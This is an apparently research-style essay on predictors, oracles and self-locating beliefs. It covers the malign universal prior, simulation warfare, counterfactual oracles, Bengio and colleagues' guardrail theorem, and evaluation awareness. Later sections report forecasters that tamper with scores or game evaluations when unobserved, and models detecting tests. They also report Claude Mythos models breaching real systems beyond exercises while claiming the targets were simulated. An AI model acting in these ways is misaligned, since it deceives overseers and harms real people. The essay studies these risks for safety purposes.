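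The oracle reasons that important decisions like this are rare in reality but take little computation to simulate, because a simulation needs to contain only the oracle and its inputs. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation. It then reasons that the simulators' most likely motive is to influence oracles in its position, and it estimates that more possible simulators share the aliens' values than humanity's. Simulators with the aliens' values would show the president approving if the oracle recommends surrender and disapproving if it recommends war. The oracle therefore predicts approval for surrender, and humanity gives up the territory.

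This version works without a rare condition whenever s is already large, because the oracle expects many more simulated decisions than real ones. A rare condition lets simulators achieve the same effect with far fewer copies.

Matolcsi identifies two mistakes. One is that the oracle's probabilities differ from those of the people who rely on it. A farmer in the surrendered territory argues that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to fool an oracle, so he is probably real. The oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if he existed, but from its own position, nothing of him exists beyond the few words it hears.

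The forecaster could reach the same impasse with its operators. A simple simulation needs only a file of weather data. If there were a thousand of these for every real run, the forecaster could be 99.9% confident that it was in one. The operator in the control room could be sure that she wasn't, because none of them includes her. Both would be using their own evidence correctly, but the operator has to decide about the crews, so the forecaster's figure is the wrong one for her to use.

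The humans also asked for a probability when they needed an expected value, which Matolcsi considers the bigger mistake. Even if the oracle assumed that the people existed too, simulating the whole Earth might take few enough resources to be worthwhile, and everyone could probably be in a simulation together. But a decision about territory matters much more if the territory is real.

### The universal prior

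Matolcsi simplifies an older argument by Paul Christiano about Solomonoff's universal prior, the most general predictor that theorists have defined. The prior covers every computer program that prints a sequence of symbols, and gives a program of L bits a weight proportional to 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. To predict what follows 0101, you compare the total weight of the programs that print 01010 with that of the programs that print 01011. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but the prior serves as an ideal standard for learning from data.

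Christiano argues that the universal prior is "malign", meaning that agents with their own aims control part of its predictions. Mark Xu explains why in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, using the task of predicting what a person will type next. One program might simulate the person's room. Another might simulate the whole universe from its beginning and pick out the keyboard. The second program could be shorter, because a universe can have simpler starting conditions than a room. A third might simulate a different, simpler universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours. The prior ignores running time, so the third program loses no weight for being extremely slow.

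The inhabitants of the simpler universe could work out that its physics is simple enough to give their behavior some weight in the prior. They could then find a place in their universe that a short program would be likely to read from, and write accurate predictions of our observations there. When someone in our universe used the prior for an important decision, the inhabitants would write a false prediction instead. The program needs no extra code for this switch, because the inhabitants come up with it themselves.

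Xu offers rough figures. The shortest known program for the Game of Life, a simple grid of cells with a few rules, takes 6 bytes. Perhaps 8 more would specify a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 more a place to read from. The total is 16 bytes, within a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. Describing the circumstances of an important decision in our universe might take a million bytes. The inhabitants can also focus on the universes where they have most to gain. If they consider only one in a million to one in a billion universes, and only one in a thousand decisions, they can give those between a billion and a trillion times as much weight. That is an advantage of 30 to 40 bits.

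Nobody knows these lengths well enough to settle the matter. An error of 56 bits, enough to store one seven-letter word, changes the ratio of two weights by a factor of about 70 million billion. Other objections don't depend on the lengths. The inhabitants of a simulated universe have no sign of which events the program prints, so they may not know where to write. In reply to a similar worry, Xu says that they could use many plausible places at once, and that an honest program also needs bits to pick out one keyboard in a whole universe. Rival groups of simulators might also cancel each other out. Xu answers that a hundred equally powerful groups could each act with a 1% chance, so that each would sometimes get its way.

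### Wyeth's change of mind

Cole Wyeth used to reject the argument. He thought that if ideal reasoning gives simulators a high probability, we should take them seriously too, and the apparent attack is just a correct belief. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* partly retracts this. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it runs on a computer, so under the universal prior its data might come from inside a star or a cloud of dust. A program that models our universe directly therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data comes from a sensor attached to a decision maker. The simulators' program can leave out much of this information, because simulators only target decision makers. But we already know that any predictor of our universe is part of it, so we have no reason to give the simulators this advantage.

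Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, argues that the advantage could be enormous. Suppose another civilisation has the same physics as ours and runs a trillion reconstructions of our planet. If it takes about as many bits to point to one reconstruction as to the real planet, each has about the same weight, and together they outweigh the real one by a trillion to one. Although this resembles SIA's counting, the weights depend on the length of the pointers, so a single simulation in a place that takes very few bits to describe could carry as much weight as a trillion in obscure ones.

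Wyeth still doubts that any civilisation could manage it. Its universe must be simple and produce intelligent life early, because specifying a very late time may take too many bits. The civilisation must care a great deal about distant universes, have plenty of computing power, and perhaps coordinate with rivals. The predictor in our universe must be able to work out what the civilisation wants. Each important moment that passes without interference is also evidence against simulators who interfere at such moments. Wei Dai suggests that the simulators could abandon each simulation after interfering and start again from an untouched copy of history, which would maintain their weight. Wyeth expects the predictor to learn eventually that it is safe, though perhaps only after many years. He guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign "in practice", and Matolcsi likewise thinks that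 this probably won't matter in the near future.

A reader of Wyeth's post is more confident and points to a mathematical guarantee. If you restrict the prior to programs below a certain length and running time, its total error exceeds that of any one of those programs by at most roughly the program's length in bits. This is true, but the guarantee is weak. Forecasting a 1% risk before a rough day, when the true risk is 40%, adds about 1.7 bits of error on average. If an honest forecasting program takes 10,000 bits, the guarantee allows about 5,900 such forecasts, or one before every rough day for 80 years. Another reader adds that a program with its own goals can wait indefinitely before making a false prediction.

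### Taylor's dilemma

If the problem is that a predictor doesn't account for being a predictor, designers could build that information in. Jessica Taylor considers this approach in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*. In her example, people want to know what someone will write after thinking for a year in a sealed room, so they feed a predictor a string of data x and ask it to continue the string. Without a self-locating update, the predictor is open to Christiano's attack, because the simulators can take into account that x is being fed to a predictor and the predictor can't.

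With the update, the predictor faces what Taylor calls simulation warfare. Alien civilisations could build many predictors of the same kind, feed them x, and follow it with a message that would let the aliens take over if the real predictor gave it as its prediction. If the aliens guess x well, most of the predictors that receive x will be theirs. A predictor that conditions on being one of these machines should then predict the aliens' message.

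Taylor argues that even if we could rule out simulations by telling that they aren't real, the aliens could use real planets instead. They could fill "zoos" with people like us and use tiny machines to control what the person in the sealed room writes.

The two sides of the dilemma aren't equally threatening. The attack on a predictor without the update requires simulators to be simple to describe, which they could be even if they ran only one simulation. Simulation warfare requires simulators to exist in large numbers, or at least to be likely enough that the number of copies they run outweighs their improbability. A predictor that made the update but followed SSA with the narrowest reference class would resist manipulation by speculative aliens, though not by aliens it had good reason to believe in.

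A limit on computing time might help, because simulating an alien civilisation is a wasteful way to predict one person. But a short, fast program could reason about aliens in the abstract, much as Taylor does, without simulating them. She reports Christiano's view that neural networks are probably safe if every step of the computation needs its own trained parameters, since extra reasoning would then require extra parameters. However, many practical networks reuse their parameters.

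### Less rare conditions, and interventions

The simplest defence is to make the condition more common. If s is 0.001, erasing 10% of reports instead of 1% reduces the simulators' share from 0.09 to 0.01. It also causes ten times as many missed warnings. In the district, this adds a power failure about every five and a half months instead of every four and a half years. Erasing fewer reports therefore reduces the harm from missed warnings but increases the risk of manipulation. A utility that considers its simulators very unlikely can keep the rate at 1%.

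For a language model, the equivalent is to ask for less. Hubinger and colleagues suggest trying conditions in order from likely to unlikely and stopping when the answers stop improving. Asking only about the past helps against a hostile AI that may already exist, but not against simulators, who can simulate the past as easily as the present.

If the designers can edit the predictor's causal model, an intervention removes the multiplication. Setting "the report is hidden" by hand provides no evidence about who hid it, so the probability of a simulation stays at s. If s and e are both 0.001, that probability is 0.001 instead of 0.50. Likewise, an AI that supposes by intervention that the gas blocked its start signal doesn't end up comparing the world with one full of saboteurs. But intervention can't help if s is already large, as it was for Matolcsi's oracle. It also isn't available for a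 model that accepts only observations, or for an oracle whose reward formula does the conditioning.

### Deciding by what is at stake

Matolcsi's own remedy is to decide by expected value. He thinks there is a decent chance that he is in a short-lived simulation and will see a thank-you message in the sky when he finishes writing. But he wouldn't bet $100 on seeing it, because his winnings would be worthless in a simulation that is about to end. He acts almost entirely as if he were in the real world, because his choices have the largest effects there.

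By the same reasoning, the operators should send out the crews. If the district is real, the crews prevent most of the failures on rough days. If it exists only as a file of weather data, sending them has no benefit or cost. The relevant risk is therefore 40%, however confident the forecaster is that it is in a simulation. Dr. Evil would reason the same way if he cared only about his bomb.

This protects whoever makes the decision, but not the forecast. An oracle that reports its own raw probabilities still reports the distorted figure, and the operators may be unable to recover the 40%. The predictor itself would have to give more weight to situations in which its answer affects more of the world. Taylor is pessimistic about this, because to choose the weights, designers would have to know in advance which parts of the universe are valuable. If they overvalued some empty region of space,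 aliens could give their zoo planets control of it.

Vanessa Kosoy replied that nobody needs to choose the weights by hand if the AI has the right goals, because it will then care most about the situations where its choices matter most. She concedes that this moves the problem to how the AI gets its goals. An AI might learn them by watching a human teacher, and simulators who can distort its predictions about the teacher can distort those goals.

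One could also have the AI refuse to be influenced by simulators, as a sensible person refuses blackmail. If simulators know that the AI will ignore them, they have no reason to simulate it. A reader of Wyeth's post proposed this, and another objected that any decision rule needs beliefs to work from. A belief planted by simulators looks like any other, so the AI doesn't know which beliefs to ignore. Hubinger and colleagues add that a policy of refusing is characteristic of an agent with aims, and people who build pure predictors are trying to avoid creating such an agent.

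### Looking for whoever could have prevented the AI

Kosoy has since designed a protocol that tries to find the simulators within a hypothesis and then discard that hypothesis. *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* (Soto, 2022) explains the protocol, whose name stands for precursor detection, classification and assistance. PreDCA is meant for an AI that learns what its user wants and helps to achieve it. Its first step uses an absence condition in a new way, to identify other agents.

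A precursor is any agent that could have prevented the AI from existing. For each hypothesis about the world, the AI checks whether each agent in it could have acted so that the AI's program never ran. The engineer who starts the forecaster is a precursor because she could have stayed at home. Soto's examples include the user's cat, which could have gnawed through the power cable, and distant aliens, who could have invaded long ago. Under a simulation hypothesis, the simulators are precursors too, because they could have left their computer off.

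The AI then classifies the precursors. If a hypothesis contains one that looks malign, such as an alien intelligence controlling everything, the AI discards the hypothesis. Otherwise it looks for its user among the remaining precursors, using a rough model of what humans are like and preferring agents whose actions affect it quickly. Finally, it infers the user's goals from what the user did before the AI existed, so it can't make its task easier by changing the user. If someone's basket holds an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato, "pick red things" is a better guess than a list of those four items, because it is simpler.

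The test has a problem much like that of conditioning on an event of zero probability. Suppose a hypothesis specifies that the engineer starts the forecaster every evening. Assuming that she doesn't contradicts the hypothesis, and Kosoy's theory gives no result for inconsistent assumptions. The test could therefore miss exactly those agents who were certain to create the AI. Kosoy proposes also applying the test to looser versions of the hypothesis, which leave open whether the engineer comes to work, provided that they take only slightly more bits to describe. She also thinks that simulators would usually run the AI only because of how it behaves, which would leave enough open for the test to find them.

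The filter wouldn't need to be perfect. If s and e are both 0.001 and the filter removes 90% of the probability of simulation hypotheses, the simulators' share after the rare event falls from 0.50 to 0.09. But a filter that rejected every hypothesis with a non-human precursor might reject the true one, because the aliens who never invaded are precursors in an ordinary world. Kosoy wants the classifier to ignore such bystanders, but has no concrete plan for building it and expects that doing so will require knowledge from outside computer science.

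Simulators might also try to impersonate the user by making some other agent appear closer to the AI. Kosoy answers that a simulation has to reproduce everything the AI can observe, including how fast the user responds to it, or the evidence will refute the hypothesis that the AI is in that simulation. This is persuasive if the simulation contains the user in full, but if the user is only a rough sketch, like Matolcsi's farmer, the AI may not recognise an agent there. Kosoy hopes for a theorem that an AI and a user who share a world, see what each other sees and start from similar assumptions will reach compatible beliefs. Such a result would rule out a case where the oracle is sure the farmer doesn't exist and the farmer is sure that he does, but for now it is a conjecture.

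Even with such a theorem, PreDCA would work only in an AI designed to keep explicit hypotheses about which programs are running and which agents affect which. The utility couldn't add it to a neural network it had trained on weather data and outage logs, because nobody knows whether such a network contains a list of hypotheses, or how to read one out of it.

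## What a trained predictor learns about its own place

A neural network that forecasts power failures doesn't begin with a theory of self-location, and Christiano and Wei Dai agree that its designers don't have to give it one. The designers only have to choose which evenings it learns from, so the absence condition becomes a rule for picking training data. But the network may still form beliefs about its own place, and this rule leaves much about them undetermined.

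### A random choice of training evenings

Engineers usually collect examples, train a system on them and then put it to use. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano describes two familiar problems with this approach. The examples may become outdated as the world changes, or the system may learn a coincidence in them that doesn't hold elsewhere. Both problems shrink if engineers keep training the system while people use it, on a random sample of the questions it gets. Christiano refines this method by drawing the sample only after the system has answered.

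In the invented district, this is the erasure scheme with a learning rule added. A program stores the network's report each evening, and a random device then selects 1% of evenings for erasure, when the report stays hidden. The day after an erasure, the program compares the report with the outage log and changes the network's parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After all other evenings, it leaves the network unchanged.

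Wei Dai points out that people may look at the weather data as much as they like, as long as the network's answer doesn't reach whatever determines the outcome.

The update treats the outcome as fixed. If the network reports a probability o before a rough day, the average change in its report is proportional to 0.40 − o, so the report settles at 40%. If the network were trained on published reports instead, the crews would stay in whenever the report was below 20%, and training on the resulting failures would raise it. Once it reached 20%, the crews would go out and training would lower it again. The report would hover around 20%, falling just below that on a third of rough evenings. Failures would follow 20% of the reports, so the forecaster would look well calibrated even though the risk was not 20% on any evening.

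When the designers decide which reports to score, they settle how likely the network's report is to stay hidden and how many instances of the network are running. The training procedure doesn't require the network to estimate either. This works only for conditions the designers can bring about, so it can't be used for a world where AI is impossible.

### What the random draw guarantees

If the network can't predict the draw, Christiano argues, there can't be any noticeable difference between the cases it trains on and the cases people use. In symbols, let x be the weather data and o the report. The event E, that the device picks this evening, is independent of both, so

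P(x, o | E) = P(x, o).

A forecaster therefore can't save its bad reports for evenings when people read them. Christiano thinks most systems don't need this precaution, and would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator. He values it as a check that extreme cases have a robust solution that takes fairly little effort.

The equation covers questions and answers but not what happens next, because the operators still send out the crews when they read a report of 40%. Good behaviour on the training evenings carries over to other evenings only in that the network keeps reporting the risk a district would face without a forecast.

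The guarantee is also weak against rare mistakes. Suppose one report in 1,000 is badly wrong. The utility would score such a report about once every 274 years, and would act on 99 others in the meantime. A service that answered a million questions a day would score ten such mistakes daily and could correct them quickly. But if a single answer could persuade its readers to give up control, there is a 99% chance that they would read it before anyone scored it.

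### Different forecasters that fit the same data

*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* concerns what a system does, and the same behaviour can have several causes. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* examines this problem for an oracle that learns from historical data, in which no outcome ever depended on its predictions. In the district, several forecasters would fit the records from before the utility had one:

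| What the forecaster predicts | Report before a rough day | Fits the old records? | Fits evenings with hidden reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next day if nobody reads its report | 40% | Yes | Yes |
| The actual next day, allowing for the effect of its own report | 20% | Yes | No |
| The actual next day, treating the utility's forecaster as somebody else's machine | 10% or 40% | Yes | Only if it reports 40% |

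A forecaster that allows for its own effect reports 20%, because no report is accurate and 20% has the smallest average error. It does as well as the others on the old records, since there was no report to allow for. Hiding reports at random reveals the difference, because failures then occur 40% of the time, not the 20% it reported. No amount of historical data can reveal this.

A forecast of 40% doesn't show how the forecaster arrived at it. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* distinguishes two ways to build a counterfactual oracle. An oracle with a counterfactual objective has a model of the world in which people will read its answer, but it aims to describe a world where they don't. An oracle with a counterfactual world model aims to describe the real world, but its model wrongly leaves out anyone reading the answer. A forecaster could also be a formula that turns wind speeds into failure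 rates and doesn't represent readers at all.

The article considers the objective of describing the hidden case much easier to achieve than a false world model, because training on hidden reports already rewards it. Removing a particular fact from a network is hard, and the network might infer that it exists from something as simple as "machines can make predictions". The article still favors the false world model where designers can achieve it, since a system that doesn't know it can affect the world has no reason to try. One could object that this safety lasts only until the system learns the truth. A forecaster that aims to describe the hidden case can learn everything about its readers without changing its answer.

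A predictor that knows about its readers could still have other motives. The article compares a counterfactual oracle with a person asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman. The person knows that the fight is fictional, but may still choose an answer that impresses friends. A forecaster whose score depends on a single number has little room to do this. But if it also writes an explanation that isn't scored, training does not determine what it tells the operators there.

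Retiring the random device would create another gap. Suppose the network has learned to report the hidden-case risk whenever a draw is possible and otherwise to minimize its error. While the draws continue, it reports 40% before every rough day. If the utility stops the draws and the network can detect this, it reports 20% before a rough day and 99% on the hot, calm evening when that forecast causes a blackout. Earlier scoring could not have corrected this, because every scored evening had a draw.

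Wei Dai's post led to a similar discussion about what "a small error" means to the system. Wei Dai had written that a simple, secure scorer makes cheating impossible, but withdrew the claim after the AI researcher Alex Turner objected that the scorer is a physical device. One forecaster might try to minimise the error in the score file, which it could do by editing the file. Another might try to minimise the true gap between its report and the outcome, which it could do by opening a circuit breaker to change the outcome. The designers want a third kind, which minimises the gap while treating the outcome as beyond its influence. All three behave identically until they get a chance to tamper. Wei Dai calls the third "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and doubts that training would find it without some way to inspect the network's workings.

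The learning algorithm also affects which aims survive training. A reader described an algorithm that leaves a network alone after a success and replaces all its parameters at random after a failure. If this runs long enough, the only networks that last are those that keep succeeding, including any that make later evenings easier. The forecaster, by contrast, is updated gradually. If it reports 30% instead of 40% before a rough day to improve its later scores, its average penalty that evening rises by 0.01, and the update pushes its report back toward 40%. Another reader replied that systems with longer-term aims might still be simpler, and so easier for training to find.

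### A forecaster that doesn't know which machine it is

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* also describes an oracle that accurately models the world, including the computer it runs on, but doesn't connect that computer with itself. In the district, such a forecaster knows that a computer in the control room will report a number and that the operators will act on it, but not that it runs on that computer. It lacks a self-locating belief, as Perry did in the supermarket when he knew only that some shopper had a torn sack.

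This ignorance removes one danger, since the forecaster can't plan to influence the operators through a report it doesn't recognise as its own, but it doesn't make the forecasts accurate. To predict the next day, the forecaster has to predict what the machine will report. It could simulate the machine, but the machine runs the same program, so the simulation would need to contain another simulation, and so on. One concern in the article is that the forecaster would end up with a self-confirming answer, even though it hadn't chosen that answer to improve its score.

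A simpler forecaster might assume that the machine will repeat its last report for a rough day. If that report was 40%, the forecaster predicts that the crews will go out, and it reports a risk of 10%. The operators read this and keep the crews in, so the risk is 40%. Before the next rough day, the forecaster assumes the machine will report 10%, so it reports 40%. The operators send the crews out, and the risk is 10%. The forecaster is wrong every time because it doesn't account for its own output being the number the operators will read.

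A forecaster that keeps a record of its calculations can check whether the machine runs the same program. The machine's report always matches the number the forecaster has just worked out. If a separate machine would match that number one time in ten, the chance of six matches in a row would be one in a million. The matches would show that the program is the same, but not whether the forecaster is that machine or another instance with the same input, which is Dr. Evil's predicament. A forecaster that considers only what its own report causes would need to know which instance it is, while one that reasons acausally could act on the match alone.

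Whether training encourages this discovery depends on the questions the model is trained on. A forecaster scored only on hidden reports would not improve its score by working out which machine it is, since nobody reads those reports. But if the utility also trained it every day to predict how many hotel rooms the crews will need, it would do better if it took into account that the operators were about to read the risk it had just calculated. The ignorance is therefore more likely to last in a narrow forecaster than in a general model trained on many tasks, some of which involve its own effects.

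### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues want training to make their predictor safe, without relying on it being ignorant of its influence. They start with a prior over causal models of the world, condition it on a fixed set of data, and train the predictor to match the resulting probabilities, called the posterior. The data has to distinguish facts from statements. A sensor reading can count as a fact, but an engineer's remark that a storm broke the line counts only as evidence that she said so. They want the predictor to explain why people write what they do without adopting those people's goals.

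Their ban on rewarding a predictor for the effects of its answers also applies, less obviously, to choosing among trained predictors. Suppose the utility trained ten versions of the forecaster and kept the one with the smallest error on published reports. On the hot, calm evening, a version that announced 99% and caused a blackout would have a smaller average penalty than one that announced a harmless 5%, so the utility would unintentionally select for causing blackouts.

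Bengio and colleagues also propose a formal definition of disinterest, which they illustrate with a marker on a number line. The marker moves one step at a time, and it moves right with whatever probability the predictor announces, provided that is between 25% and 75%. Every announcement in this range is self-confirming, so a predictor could steer the marker to +10 by announcing 75% when the marker is left of +10 and 25% when it is right of it. Since left and right are otherwise alike, a disinterested predictor that announces 75% at −5 must announce 25% at +5. It therefore can't steer to +10, which would require 75% at both. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still steer to zero. They require the training process to respect such symmetries, but concede that this is difficult to test from a system's behaviour.

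Users who want to know what a forecast would cause can ask for the probability of a failure given do(report = 20%), which is 10%, or given do(report = 19%), which is 40%. The released report is a named variable like any other in the predictor's model, so the predictor can answer as an engineer would. It can do this without identifying the report as its own, and doing so wouldn't change the correct answer.

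A separate program chooses which forecast to release. It searches for a number that the predictor would still forecast after people had read it. No such number exists before a rough day, so the program releases the number with the smallest mismatch, 20%, which is ten percentage points above the resulting risk. On the hot, calm evening, 5% and 99% would both qualify, and the program chooses between them by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as preferring the number with less predicted harm.

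Before releasing an answer, a guardrail compares the log-odds of a specified harm if the answer goes out with the log-odds under an absence condition, in which the system gives no prediction. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The guardrail blocks any answer that raises them by a set threshold or more. If the harm is a power failure, releasing an answer of 99% raises the log-odds from −2.9 to 4.6, so any threshold up to 7.5 would block it. Before a rough day, releasing an answer of 20% lowers the risk from 40% to 10%, so the guardrail allows it.

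The comparison assumes that silence is the cautious choice. Suppose the designers had specified the harm as a serious road accident involving a repair crew, and sending the crews out raised its probability from 0.01% to 0.1%. The log-odds would rise by 2.3, so a guardrail with a threshold of 2 would withhold the storm warning and leave the district with a 40% risk of a blackout. Bengio and colleagues say that settings where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

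Their safety theorem uses a similar baseline. They call a predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, deploying it raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit compared with never giving any prediction. Among predictors with about the same training error, let R be the largest fraction that is dangerous before training begins, and let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction. The theorem states that

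P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

The proof is short algebra and would work for any definition of danger. The guarantee therefore needs an absence condition only to specify which harm counts as the system's doing, and the separate argument for the predictor's accuracy doesn't need one. The condition is also mild. It concerns an empty output that the designers set by intervention, so the predictor never has to suppose that it isn't running.

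The theorem's guarantee is strong only if C and R are small, and neither can be calculated directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In an example with a mental-health chatbot, harm requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If the errors were independent and each had a 1% chance, the probability would be 10^(−20,000), although the theorem doesn't assume independence. This reasoning doesn't cover harm from a single mistake, such as a report of 10% that keeps the crews in before a rough day. The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's probabilities, so if hypotheses about simulators already dominated the posterior, a predictor that reproduced it faithfully could count as safe when it wasn't.

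### What current models believe about being tested

Some AI systems already form beliefs about their situation. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Abdelnabi and Salem as evidence that models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. They also cite a 2026 finding that language models can recognise dropout applied to their internal activity. Dropout switches off random parts of a network and is mainly a training technique, so recognising it could help a model tell training from use.

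The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models before their release. It considers oversight increasingly critical because developers can't yet guarantee that AI systems will always behave as intended. Its tests indicate that several properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving system are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

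Tests before release are also less informative if a model can tell them from ordinary use. How well it can do so depends on how often it suspects a test during tests and how often it suspects one during ordinary use. Suppose one conversation in 100 is a test, and a model suspects a test in 90% of tests and 10% of other conversations. Its suspicion then raises the probability of a test only from 1% to about 8%. If it also suspected a test in 90% of other conversations, the probability would stay at 1%.

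The AI company Anthropic has looked for signs that such beliefs affect what its models do, and cheema (2026) discusses the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes.

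Models can also be wrong about where they are. In July 2026, UK AISI gave the earlier Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, but with real internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

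Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents, in which people falsely told Claude models during evaluations that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected the models to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

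These incidents count against relying on a false world model outside pure prediction. A forecaster has less reason to manipulate its readers if it believes nobody will read its report, but an agent that believes its targets aren't real also has less reason to leave them alone. It is unclear, though, how much a stated belief about being in a simulation causes such behavior and how much it is an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

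The evidence shows that current models reason about what kind of situation they are in and sometimes act on what they conclude. It is weaker evidence about self-location in the philosophers' sense, because a test usually differs from ordinary use in its wording or files, and a model can notice this as it notices anything else about its input. SIA and SSA disagree about cases where the evidence is identical and only the number of instances differs. Researchers could find out which principle a model follows by describing the nine-instance arrangement to it and seeing whether it puts the chance of an outage-prone grid at 90% or 50%.

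None of these studies involved asking a model to suppose its own absence, either. Skill at recognising tests wouldn't help a model evade a random draw made after it answers, because the hidden and published cases look the same when it writes. But it could help the model notice that the draws had stopped. Researchers could check for this by training a forecaster on randomly hidden reports, then telling it truthfully that people will read every report from now on. If its forecast for a rough day moved from 40% towards 20%, it had learned to describe the hidden case only while someone might score it on that case.
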